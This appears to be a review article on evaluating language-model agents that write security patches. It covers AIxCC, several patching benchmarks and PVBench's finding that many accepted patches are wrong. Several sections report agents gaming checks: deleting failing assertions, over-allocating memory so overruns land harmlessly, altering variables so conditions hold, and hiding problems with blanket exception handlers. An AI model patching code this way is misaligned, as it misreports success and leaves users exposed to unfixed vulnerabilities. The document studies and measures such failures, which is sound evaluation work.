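# Using language-model agents to write security patches: testing the patches, patches that only satisfy the tests, and dual use

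## Security patches and the agents that write them

A security patch is a change to a program's source code that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not. People have mostly written these patches by hand, and the amount of work is growing. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites the US National Vulnerability Database for 40,009 new CVEs (public identifiers of known vulnerabilities) in 2024, 38% more than in 2023. Language-model agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read a repository, edit files and run commands. It takes a bug report and returns a patch. It is easy to check that the patched program no longer crashes, but much harder to check that the patch is right.

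### One bug, from crash to fix

Suppose a program written in C loads weather records from a file. Each record begins with one byte that gives the length of a station's name, and the name follows. The file format allows names of up to 32 bytes. Three functions in a file called record.c do the loading:

```c
int read_length(FILE *f) {
    return fgetc(f);              /* the mistake: lets through anything up to 255 */
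}

void copy_name(char *name, FILE *f, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        name[i] = fgetc(f);       /* the crash */
}

int load_record(FILE *f) {
    int n = read_length(f);
    if (n < 0) return BAD_RECORD;
    char *name = malloc(32);
    copy_name(name, f, n);
    ...
}
```

A record with a stated length of 200 makes `copy_name` write 168 bytes past the end of a 32-byte block of memory. C does not prevent this. The program may appear to run normally, fail much later in another part of the code, or, if an attacker chose the bytes, do what the attacker wants. The flaw is an "out-of-bounds write", a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness.

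Nobody has to read the code to find this bug. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail, and a fuzzer would soon try a file whose first byte is 200. That file is the proof of concept, or PoC: an input that triggers the vulnerability. To catch the error at the moment it happens, developers compile the program with a sanitizer, extra instrumentation that stops the program and prints a report when it makes a memory error. Here the report would look roughly like this:

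```
ERROR: heap-buffer-overflow, WRITE of size 1
    #0 copy_name     record.c:7
    #1 load_record   record.c:14
    #2 main          main.c:21
0 bytes after a 32-byte region
```

The numbered lines are the crash stack, the chain of function calls that was active when the program stopped. `read_length` is not in it because that function had already returned. A sanitizer detects a bad memory access at the point where the program uses a bad value, but the line that let the value in may be many calls away or in another file.

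The developers changed `read_length` to return −1 for any length above 32, so that `load_record` rejects the record. The commit that records this change, called the fix commit, also adds a test with two files. The test checks that a file with a stated length of 200 is rejected as a bad record and that a file with a name of exactly 32 bytes loads in full. The developers' test joins the project's existing regression tests, which show whether old behaviour still works.

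Suppose a different patch stops the loop in `copy_name` after 32 bytes. The crash disappears, and the old regression tests still pass because they load ordinary files. But 168 letters of the long name remain unread in the file, and the program will read the next one as the length of the next record. Any other part of the program that calls `read_length` and does its own copying is as vulnerable as before. This patch fails the developer's test, but an evaluation that reruns only the PoC and the old tests would score the two patches the same.

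### The agent's loop

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe how a patching agent is usually set up. A general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions, limits and a working environment. The harness supplies a description of the bug and a copy of the repository from before the fix, sometimes with the PoC and build instructions. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

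On the weather program, the agent would start from the sanitizer report. It builds the program and runs it on the PoC to reproduce the crash; otherwise, a later run without a crash wouldn't show that the patch worked. Then it has to find the cause, which is usually the hard part. It traces `n` from `copy_name` to the caller, `load_record`, and then to `read_length`, reading each function along the way. It edits the file, rebuilds the program, reruns the PoC and runs the regression tests. If any step fails, the model receives the error message, and the agent reads more code or tries another edit. Once everything passes, it submits the patch. The agent normally doesn't have the developer's test, which evaluators keep for grading.

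*PATCHAGENT*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, describes an early system of this kind, built on models from 2024. One of its cases resembles the weather bug. The sanitizer stopped WASM3, an interpreter for the compact program format WebAssembly, in a function called `Compile_BlockStat`. The mistake was in `GetOpInfo`, which did not appear in the crash stack. That function had taken an address from a table without checking that the table was long enough. The researchers first tried a plain agent with tools for viewing code, finding definitions and testing patches. It looked at three lines around the crash, never opened `GetOpInfo`, and put a check in the wrong place. When they reset it and ran it again, it wrote much the same patch. A human expert traced the address back to `GetOpInfo` and put the check there.

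PatchAgent adds help at the points where the plain agent went wrong. It trims the sanitizer report to the relevant parts, fetches related definitions before the model requests them, and returns failed patches with an instruction to try something different. It also corrects wrong line numbers in the model's requests and edits. These corrections mattered most. On a sample of 75 flaws, switching them off cut the repair rate with GPT-4o from 77% to 39%. Some bugs arise because a program uses memory after releasing it. A model can stop the sanitizer from reporting such a bug by deleting the release, but the program then leaks memory, so PatchAgent rejects patches that add leaks.

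The full test covered 178 real vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ programs. PatchAgent repaired 164 (92%) when the successes of five models were pooled, and 151 (85%) with the best single model, Claude 3 Opus. "Repaired" here means only that a patch passed the security and functional tests. The runs also produced 33,336 patches that failed, 45% because of syntax errors, 49% on the security test and 6% on the functional tests. Agents now attempt harder tasks, in which nobody tells them what the flaw is or where it is. In *CWE-bench* (2026), the best agent succeeds on 67% of tasks at the first attempt.

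Automated repair is older than language models. Template tools apply ready-made fixes and can do little about flaws their templates don't cover. Search tools try edits from a predefined space until one works. Constraint tools derive a condition that must hold for the program not to crash, then write code to enforce it. One of these, ExtractFix, derives the condition by symbolic execution, which means running the program on symbols instead of actual values. The computation this requires can grow very quickly as the number of possible paths increases. Other tools train a model on pairs of broken and fixed code, and these need large datasets that, as Wei and colleagues point out, rarely exist. Many of the older tools also needed someone to tell them where the faulty code was. On 28 flaws from ExtractFix's own test set, ExtractFix's patches removed the flaw and passed the functional tests in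 16 cases, while Yu and colleagues report that PatchAgent succeeded in all 28. An agent's main advantage is that it can read more of the program when a patch fails.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

PatchAgent started from a flaw that someone else had already found. The AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, required teams to build systems that both find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software, with no human help once a round had begun. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit to spend over about 143 hours. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and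 23 in Java. The organisers had written most of these vulnerabilities themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

Some tasks covered a whole codebase. Others came with a proposed change to the code, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. Every scored task included fuzz targets, which are small programs that pass generated input into the project. Many also included functional tests, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025).

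DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the prices. A patch earned up to 6 points and a PoC up to 2. Systems could also earn a point for judging whether an automated warning about the code was correct, and more for linking a patch to the right PoC. Speed counted. A patch was worth

6 × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)),

so it earned 6 points at the start, 4.5 at half time and 3 at the deadline. Accuracy counted too. The organisers multiplied each task's total by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. This is a lenient formula for anyone who is mostly right. At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible, at 50% it is 6%, and only at 20% does it reach 41%.

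A patch scored only if it built, passed the functional tests and stopped every PoC for that vulnerability, including those found by rival teams and the organisers. This is a much better check than a single crashing file. A patch to the weather program that protected `load_record` but not another caller would fail if any competitor's PoC reached that other caller. The guide also barred "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example is stopping a double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, by removing every call that releases memory. The organisers also reviewed the patches by hand after the round, so, as *PatchIsland* (2026) points out, stopping the PoCs and passing the tests was not enough.

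The seven systems differed considerably in design but used the same repair loop: diagnose the cause (some skipped this step), generate a patch, validate it, try again on failure, then drop duplicates and submit. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran eight different patching agents and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch. But Team Atlanta describe a patch that passes a rerun of the PoC as only "likely correct". A patch that just wraps a Java program in a handler that suppresses every exception would also pass.

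Two sets of results are in circulation. Carney, DARPA's programme manager, announced the outcome in August 2025 with the slides *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which reported that 77% of 70 synthetic vulnerabilities were found and 61% were patched. The organisers later recounted the vulnerabilities and arrived at 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the corrected figures.

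| Round | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| Final, as first announced | 54 of 70 (77%) | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Final, as corrected | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

The 77% and 61% figures therefore use the right counts but a denominator that DARPA has withdrawn. The corrected page also contains an error. One sentence gives 68% as the share of *identified* vulnerabilities that were patched, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. Both versions give the same figure of 54 million lines of code. All these totals combine seven systems, so none of them shows what a single system could do.

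DARPA reported an average time of 45 minutes to submit a patch and an average cost of about $152 per task. According to the slides, the $152 covers any successful submission, whether a proof of concept (PoC), a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle of these. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by the 43 synthetic flaws patched gives roughly $8,300 per flaw, including the cost of finding it.

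The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11; Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA then offered another $1.4 million for work on software in use, and the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time that programme ended in March 2026.

### Three questions

Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the PoC and crash report for each of the 63 flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts judged 20 of 53 patches wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, but their errors were like those in the weather program. The agents added a check at the crash site when the cause lay elsewhere, or fixed one path and left another open.

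Some scores from the final would be misleading as measures of how well language models repair code. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second on points for PoCs, with 70.1, but scored only 14.2 for patches, largely because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, and the most likely trigger was a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. PatchAgent's 92% also needs careful interpretation, because no single model reached it.

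Every system in the final was built to produce crashing inputs as well as patches, and the rules required the teams to publish their code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt these systems for attack, but argue that defenders gain more because they can find and patch flaws before attackers use them. This advantage depends on how quickly fixes reach users. The commit that fixed the weather program shows the faulty line and includes a file that triggers the bug, and anyone who has not installed the update is still running that line.

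## Choosing the vulnerabilities and preparing the tasks

To test an agent on the weather program, an evaluator needs the program as it stood just before the fix. Getting that version takes up much of the work of building an evaluation, even though projects keep their old versions. It also determines which flaws end up in the test.

Evaluators everywhere follow much the same procedure. They collect reports of vulnerabilities and find the commit that fixed each one. They take the code from that commit's direct parent, the last version with the flaw, and package it with its compiler, libraries and build commands in a container, an isolated environment that runs the same way on any machine. Then they run the PoC or the developer's test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the flaw. If it fails on both, that suggests a broken build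 or a fix that doesn't work. In the weather program, the file with a stated length of 200 crashes the old version and the new version rejects it, so the task qualifies.

### Rebuilding old software

Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed more than 1,000 open-source projects since 2016, and it stores a crashing input for each flaw it finds. These flaws can serve as tasks only if the old vulnerable versions can be built, and Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *ARVO*, found that 63% of the versions they tried would not build with existing methods. The usual cause is the other software that a program depends on. For example, the image editor ImageMagick uses 15 separate components. OSS-Fuzz's own tool rolls ImageMagick back to the old version but leaves the components at their current versions, which are incompatible with it. Build scripts also download files from addresses that no longer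 work.

ARVO rolls each component back to the version that was current at the time and replaces dead addresses for missing files. Eight years of history contained 53 distinct missing files, so replacing the addresses takes a few hours of manual work per season. In a direct comparison, ARVO reproduced 81% of the flaws, while the older method reproduced 37%. The dataset now holds 6,138 flaws from 311 projects. An earlier team took more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 flaws by hand, about ten hours each.

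Researchers must also find the commit that fixed each flaw. OSS-Fuzz typically reruns each PoC once a day and marks the flaw as fixed when the crash stops, which narrows the fix only to a range of commits. For one ImageMagick flaw, the commit that OSS-Fuzz identified only updated the change log, and the real fix was among 14 commits that changed 83 files. ARVO searches such a range by bisection. It builds the middle commit, runs the PoC, discards the half that cannot contain the fix, and repeats, so 14 commits take about four builds. Mei and colleagues put the accuracy of the patches located this way at 89.4%. They also found errors in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, including more than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed although the PoC still crashed the newest version.

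### What each source of flaws costs

Public CVEs cover the widest range of real mistakes, but a CVE entry is mostly prose and often comes without a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw. Wei and colleagues selected 1,000 CVEs in Python, Go and JavaScript for PatchEval. They found public PoCs for 442 of them, allowed two hours to get each one running, and succeeded with 192. They tried to write PoCs for the other 558, again with a two-hour limit, and succeeded with 38. Evaluators can therefore test patches by running them on 230 tasks, but for the other 770 they can only compare the agent's patch with the developers' patch without running it.

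Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lost even more candidates in building *VulnRepairEval*, which started with 449 Python CVEs and ended with 23. They collected 2,493 links from the official records, and a language model sorted the linked pages and flagged runnable exploit code for 109 CVEs.

One way to save this labour is to look for fixes that already come with a test. For *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only Python advisories that they could trace to exactly one fix commit, and only if that commit added or changed tests. They read each test to confirm that it checked the security behaviour, exercised the code that the fix changed, and matched the advisory. The project's ordinary tests had to pass before and after the fix. This produced 100 tasks from 60 projects, with 86 of the tasks from 2023 or later. This method leaves out every project whose developers don't write tests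 for their security fixes, and every flaw that took several commits to repair.

Agents can also prepare the tasks. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, began with 38,201 entries in a public vulnerability database. Of these, 4,836 had usable bug reports, and 898 also had a sanitizer report. One agent then tried to build each program, a second to obtain a working PoC, and a third to assemble the fix. They succeeded in 81.7%, 39.4% and 69.2% of the cases that reached them, which left 200 tasks, or 22% of the 898. The average cost was $0.87 per case. *AgenticRepair* (2026) notes that SEC-bench has since gained another 100 tasks from OSS-Fuzz.

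The low success rate for PoCs also skews the benchmark towards flaws that are easier to reproduce. The agents verified 21 of 34 candidates from the small Ruby interpreter mruby but only 2 of 48 from PHP, which is large and complicated. Five projects supply 132 of the 200 original tasks. A score on those tasks therefore largely reflects performance on a few C programs with well-documented bugs. The tasks leave out the flaws that were hardest to reproduce, which may well be among the hardest to fix.

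Flaws found by fuzzing take less work to prepare because each one comes with a PoC and a build script, but they cover a narrower range. ARVO covers memory errors in C and C++ that crash the program every time. A missing permission check does not crash the program, so a sanitizer does not report it. Bugs that depend on timing also tend to be missing. When Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 bugs in the Linux kernel, 20 programs built and ran but did not crash, typically because the bug depended on timing.

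Meta built AutoPatchBench (2025) by selecting 136 of the more than 5,000 flaws then in ARVO. Each fix had to change C or C++ source code outside the fuzz target. The vulnerable and fixed versions both had to build, and the crash had to recur reliably with a readable crash stack and disappear after the fix. The fixed version also had to undergo further fuzzing without a new crash. This last requirement is unusual and valuable because it tests the developers' patch as well as the PoC. A simpler subset of 113 tasks contains only flaws whose cause lies within one function.

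The fixes for CVEs and fuzzing finds are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Writing new flaws by hand, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did, avoids this but takes a lot of work, and hand-built benchmarks generally stay small. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives the example of BountyBench, which relies entirely on manual work and has 40 tasks. A compromise is to place new flaws in existing repositories, as in CWE-bench. The code is real and the fixes are new, but the flaws are deliberate, so they may be easier or harder to notice than a programmer's accidental mistakes.

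### The fix commit is a doubtful answer key

Every evaluation built on past flaws treats some patch as correct, usually the developers' own. If that patch passes the before-and-after test, it stopped one PoC, but it may still be a poor standard for judging other patches.

Developers often put a security fix in the same commit as refactoring, new features or documentation. This is the most common defect in reference patches. It is harmless to users, but an evaluator who compares an agent's patch with the whole commit will mark the agent down for leaving out changes unrelated to the flaw. Four security researchers on the PatchEval team went through all 1,000 fix commits, compared each change with the CVE description, and kept only the lines needed to remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and revised 103 of the patches, about one in ten, because some still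 contained unrelated edits and others were unsuitable as fixes.

A commit can also stop the crash without fixing its cause. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in ARVO's records for the graphics library Skia. The flaw was a write or read beyond a block of memory, and the commit marked as its fix deleted a few lines that controlled the size of one value in the fuzzer's input format. The saved PoC then no longer triggered the crash, but the faulty code was still there. Bisection can't detect this because it only looks for the commit at which the crash stopped.

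Developers can also identify the right cause but fix only part of it. The Python library PyYAML reads YAML, a text format for settings and data, and a YAML file can ask the library to create Python objects. Launchpad's *CVE 2020-1747* records that in versions before 5.3.1, an attacker could run any code on a machine by getting a program to load a malicious file with the function `full_load`. The developers added a blacklist of properties that a file could not set. In July 2020, an engineer explained in Red Hat's *CVE-2020-14343 PyYAML* that attackers could still get around the blacklist. The flaw received a new identifier, and NVD's *CVE-2020-14343 Detail* attributes it to "an incomplete fix for CVE-2020-1747". In version 5.4, a change preserved in Google's *Fix for CVE-2020-14343* moved three of the functions that create such objects from `full_load` to `unsafe_load`, whose name warns programmers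 of the risk.

Suppose an evaluator had built a task from the first PyYAML fix. The original exploit works before that fix and fails after it, so the task would pass the before-and-after test. An agent that wrote a similar blacklist would get full marks, but one that removed the dangerous functions from `full_load`, as the developers eventually did, might fail if an older test still used those functions. Wang and colleagues list other incomplete official fixes in the image library Pillow and the web framework Django.

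To deal with these defects, Shen and colleagues audited the patch for every task in PatchBench. They worked out the cause of each flaw themselves and checked whether the developers' patch addressed it. They discarded the task if it didn't. More often, the patch addressed the cause but included unrelated edits, which they removed. They also adapted each patch to the benchmark's code, because they had moved the old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewritten the surrounding lines to keep models from repeating a remembered fix. They judge an agent's work on each of the 213 tasks by whether its patched program behaves like the program with the resulting reference patch.

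SEC-bench automated more of this work. Its third agent extracts the relevant changes from one or more commits and writes a patch itself if no official fix works, so some reference patches may come from a language model. Two of the researchers compared the patches with the official ones to rule out any that just deleted the vulnerable code, and a script then found 17 tasks that still needed correction. A mistake in a reference patch matters less than it would in PatchBench, because SEC-bench grades an agent by rerunning the PoC and does not compare its patch with the reference.

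### What the agent is told

The same vulnerability can be easy or very hard to patch, depending on what the agent is given. Vul4Py gives the agent the CVE identifier and the files and line numbers that the developers changed, and lets it run the benchmark's validation commands while it works. This mainly measures whether the agent can write a correct fix once it has been told where to look. VulnRepairEval gives the model the complete vulnerable file, and the model has to find the flaw within it. PatchEval has one setting that provides the vulnerable function and another that provides only the repository and a description of the vulnerability. The second setting resembles the situation of a maintainer who has a written advisory and must work out which code it refers to.

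SEC-bench and PatchBench give the agent a proof of concept (PoC) and a sanitizer report, which is what a developer gets from a fuzzing service. The task tests whether the agent can trace a crash to its cause and repair it. Lee and colleagues had to remove patches from some of the bug reports because developers had posted them in the discussion, which then contained the answer. They kept the rest of the discussion because a real engineer would have it too.

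A crash report helps most when the mistake is in one of the functions on the crash stack. Shen and colleagues therefore kept only flaws that the developers had repaired somewhere else. They also measured how much the route to the repair overlaps with the route to the crash. Let *P* be the set of functions on the call stack when the PoC first reaches the code that the developers changed, and *C* the set of functions on the crash stack. The overlap is

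ρ = |*P* ∩ *C*| ÷ |*P* ∪ *C*|,

the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in either, and it could be at most ½. In the weather program, *P* contains `main`, `load_record` and `read_length`, while *C* contains `main`, `load_record` and `copy_name`. Two of the four functions appear in both, so ρ = ½ and the bug just qualifies.

In the hardest setting, the agent gets no diagnosis. CWE-bench gives it a repository, a description of the system and a threat model, which sets out the kinds of attack that the system must withstand, but doesn't tell it how many places are vulnerable. The task is therefore an audit, in which the agent has to find a flaw before it can fix it. This setting is the closest to protecting software against flaws that nobody has reported, but failures are harder to interpret because the agent may have missed the flaw or found it and repaired it badly. *CyberGym-E2E*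 also covers the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it, and adds a patch-only version that helps to separate the two skills.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Kinds of weakness | Source of flaws | Information given | Checks on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnRepairEval | 23 | Python | 9 types | CVEs | Vulnerable files | Original exploit |
| Vul4Py | 100 | Python | 60 CWEs | CVEs | CVE identifier, files and lines | Developer's test, regression tests |
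| PatchEval | 230 runnable | Python, Go, JavaScript | 39 CWEs | CVEs | Description, with or without the function | PoC, regression tests |
| AutoPatchBench | 136 | C, C++ | 11 crash types | Fuzzing (ARVO) | Crash stack, PoC | PoC, more fuzzing, comparison with reference |
| SEC-bench | 300 | C, C++ | Memory errors | 200 CVEs, 100 from fuzzing | Description, crash report, PoC | Build, PoC |
| PatchBench | 213 | C, C++ | 16 CWEs | Fuzzing finds moved to newer code | Crash report, PoC | Many PoCs, comparison with reference, regression tests |
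| CWE-bench | 250 | Eight | 185 CWEs | Newly injected | Threat model | Exploits, functional tests |

### How CWE-bench works

For each of CWE-bench's 250 tasks, the researchers took an open-source repository with a real CVE and injected new vulnerabilities into it. A task targets a single CWE but may contain several vulnerable places. *CWE-bench* gives the example of a file server that lets users read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one request handler with this mistake, but the defender has to find and repair every such handler without disabling downloads, which are the server's purpose.

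The agent has one hour and no internet access beyond its own model. When it submits or runs out of time, the benchmark scores whatever is in the repository:

*R* = *S* × *F*.

*S* is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits written for the task and 0 otherwise. *F* is 1 if the tests of the program's normal functions still pass and 0 otherwise. An untouched repository has *F* = 1 but scores zero because *S* = 0. Deleting the vulnerable feature may give *S* = 1, but it also scores zero because *F* = 0. There is no partial credit, so a patch that repairs four handlers out of five scores zero if an exploit reaches the fifth.

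Because the agent may fix a flaw in an unexpected way, the tests have to check the program's behaviour rather than the form of its code. The researchers first confirmed that their reference patch passed the tests and that the unmodified repository failed them. Then they gave patched repositories to panels of language-model judges, which could read the code, build it and run the tests. The judges assessed whether the patch fixed the vulnerability, preserved ordinary behaviour, stopped variants of the attack, did not interfere with the grading, and built and ran properly. Their verdicts do not affect the final score, but a person reviewed every case where the panel and the tests disagreed. Some of these reviews revealed incomplete repairs that had passed, and the researchers added tests to catch them. Others revealed tests that required a patch to have the same structure as the reference patch,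 and the researchers replaced these with tests of behaviour.

People also checked every task. The instruction had to read like a real request and give the agent enough information to infer everything the tests checked. The published fix for the repository's original CVE had to fail the tests, so that an agent could not pass by remembering it.

The researchers released 100 tasks with their tests, reference patches and records of the agents' attempts, and kept 150 private. Anyone can inspect the public tasks for mistakes in the grading, while the fixes for the private ones stay out of training data. The public tasks cover 91 CWEs and the private ones 126, and some CWEs appear in both sets.

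CWE-bench covers a much wider range of vulnerabilities than the benchmarks built on sanitizers. It includes access control, authentication, cryptography and program logic errors as well as memory errors, in ten classes with 17 to 40 tasks each. Even so, it has tasks for only 183 of the 956 active weaknesses in the CWE catalogue, plus two since retired from the catalogue. Another 511 would fit the same format but have no task yet, and the largest gap is in access control. The remaining 262 fall outside the benchmark's classes, and many of them, such as needlessly complex code, have no exploit that could show whether a repair worked.

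## Checking whether a patch is correct

A correct security patch meets two requirements. Every input that used to trigger the flaw must now be safe, and every benign input must give the output that the correctly fixed program gives. To put this in symbols, let *P* be the program with the agent's patch and *R* the correctly fixed program. Let *T* be the set of inputs that triggered the flaw in the old program, and *A* the set of inputs that *R* accepts. The patch is correct if

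*P*(*x*) is safe for every *x* in *T*, and

*P*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) for every *x* in *A*.

Shen and colleagues state the requirement for PatchBench in a similar way. The first condition lets the program either reject a dangerous input or handle it properly. The second covers all the benign inputs, but *A* can also contain members of *T*. If a reasonable request crashed the old program, the patched program must answer it correctly without crashing.

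Nobody can check these conditions in full. There are too many inputs to try, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Evaluators therefore check samples, and the choice of sample determines which mistakes they catch. For example, the weather program might have a second function that also calls `read_length` and does its own copying. Three patches to this program could each be wrong in a different way. The first stops the copying loop after 32 bytes. The second rejects every name longer than 31 bytes, which is one byte too strict. The third rejects long names correctly, but only in `load_record`.

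| Check | Stops the loop at 32 | Rejects names over 31 | Protects only `load_record` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Original PoC | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Old regression tests | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Developer's test | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Many PoCs | Fails if one reaches the second caller | Passes | Fails if one reaches the second caller |
| Outputs compared on benign inputs | Passes | Fails if a name has exactly 32 bytes | Passes |

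All three patches are wrong, so every "passes" in the table is a miss. No row catches all three.

### Builds, crashes and old tests

A successful build shows only that the patch is valid code. Rerunning the PoC shows only that one input no longer crashes the program. If the flaw depends on timing, a single clean run doesn't show even that, so Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times. The more serious weakness is that agents have often rerun the PoC themselves before submitting, so the check rejects few of their patches. The three best agents on PatchBench each passed more than 97% of the original PoCs but solved less than 60% of the tasks.

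Regression tests can catch a patch that removes the crash by breaking something else. How well they do this depends on what the project tests, and they are likely to have a gap near the flaw, because the developers would probably have found the bug themselves if an old test had exercised the faulty case. When Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude models on 112 old bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust, between 94.6% and 97.3% of the results passed the regression tests, so the tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones.

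The developer's test also checks that the program behaves as expected on crashing inputs and similar ones. Many evaluations leave this test out, although the fix commit often includes it.

### The PHP range() bug

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026; lead author Zheng Yu also led the work on PatchAgent) illustrates the possible consequences of this omission with a bug in the programming language PHP. PHP's `range()` function takes a start and an end, each a number or a string, and returns the values between them. According to PHP.Watch, a site that documents the language, the function returns floating-point numbers if any argument is one. So `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one. Instead it crashed, and the release notes for PHP 8.3.3, reproduced by PHP.Watch, list that call as bug GH-13094.

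The function gives each argument a number for its type. A floating-point number gets 5 and an ordinary string gets 6. A single digit in quotes, like `'0'`, gets 7, because it could be text or a number. If either argument has a type of 6 or more, the function enters a branch that deals with text, where it must check whether one of the arguments is really a number. As a shortcut, the developers had the function add the two types and compare the sum with 12, twice the value for a string. A sum below 12 meant that at least one argument was a number, and the function went on to the code that handles numbers.

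The shortcut works when the sum is 5 + 6 = 11, but for `range(9.9, '0')` the sum is 5 + 7 = 12, which is not below 12. The function therefore treats both arguments as text, uses the stored value 9.9 as the location of a string, and crashes.

The number 7 has caused some confusion because elsewhere in PHP it means an array. Yu and colleagues describe the crash as a mix of a floating-point number and an array, and Le and colleagues, who retell the example, give the PoC as `range(9.9, [])`. But a real array should never get that far, because according to PHP's release notes, `range()` was changed to throw a type error when it receives one.

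The developers changed one line, so that the function looks at each type separately:

```diff
- if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
+ if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

Since 5 is less than 6, the call now goes to the numeric code. The automatically generated patch left the faulty sum alone and added two checks further down, just before the function reads the text. In outline:

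```
if the first argument is not a string, raise an error
if the second argument is not a string, raise an error
```

The generated patch also stops the crash, and PHP's roughly 18,700 regression tests still pass. The developers' test runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with a list of ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. PHP returns this list with the developers' patch, but with the generated patch it stops with an error that the first argument must be a valid string.

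The developer's test here uses the same call as the crash report and adds only the correct answer. The call belongs to both *T* and *A*, and the generated patch meets the first condition for this call but not the second.

### PVBench

To find out how common such patches are, Yu and colleagues built PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. Of these, 43 are in PHP, 33 in the standard Python interpreter and 26 in the compiler project LLVM. Each vulnerability had to come with a PoC, a regression suite and a developer's test. They also required that the fix add no new features, since otherwise the test might check for behavior that the old program never had and that no agent could guess.

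The tests differ by project. PHP's tests compare the program's output with a stored answer. For the data library HDF5, a short program repeats the sequence of calls that used to cause a crash and checks what each call returns. Python's tests are Python scripts that repeat the dangerous call and check that it raises the right kind of error.

The researchers ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent, each with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the six combinations had five attempts at each flaw, so there were 6,270 attempts in all. Of these, 2,952 produced a patch that passed the PoC and the regression tests, and 1,250 of those then failed the developer's test. This gives a false discovery rate, the share of accepted patches that a stricter check rejects, of

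1,250 ÷ 2,952 = 42.3%.

Passing the developer's test doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct either. The researchers read all 1,702 patches that passed and compared them with the developers' fixes.

| What happened to the patch | Patches | Share of the 2,952 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the developer's test | 1,250 | 42.3% |
| Passed, and matched the developers' fix in meaning | 1,266 | 42.9% |
| Passed, and worked but did more computation | 56 | 1.9% |
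| Passed, and worked but was less clearly correct | 208 | 7.0% |
| Passed by circumventing a check | 172 | 5.8% |

Only 43% of the patches that an ordinary evaluation would have counted as successes did the same thing as the developers' fix. Including the slower and less clear patches, which also work, brings the figure to 52%. The slower ones are often fine. In one Python bug, a clean-up routine read entries that the program had not yet filled in. The developers' fix recorded how many entries were ready, while the generated patch set every entry to empty in advance. That takes longer for a long list, but few users would notice.

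The 172 circumventions are much worse, because they passed every automatic check. Some gave the program a far larger block of memory than it needed, so that the overrun landed somewhere harmless. Others deleted a failing assertion (a line that stops the program when a condition that should always be true is false), or changed a variable just before it so that the condition would hold. If these count as errors too, 48% of the 2,952 patches were wrong or at least failed a test.

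The overall rate mostly reflects PatchAgent, which produced 1,671 of the 2,952 patches, but the other systems were not much different. False discovery rates ranged from 32.3% for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 to 49.8% for San2Patch with the same model. A low rate doesn't make a system the best choice. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 19.6% of SWE-agent's attempts passed the developer's test, compared with 50.1% of PatchAgent's, which had a false discovery rate of 40.1%.

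The failures were concentrated in particular flaws. For 65 of the 209 flaws, every patch that passed the ordinary checks also passed the developer's test, while for 59, every such patch failed it. Running the agent again and choosing the most common answer would not have helped with those 59. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that some flaws are inherently hard to repair, but it could also mean that some tests require behaviour an agent cannot infer from the code and the crash report.

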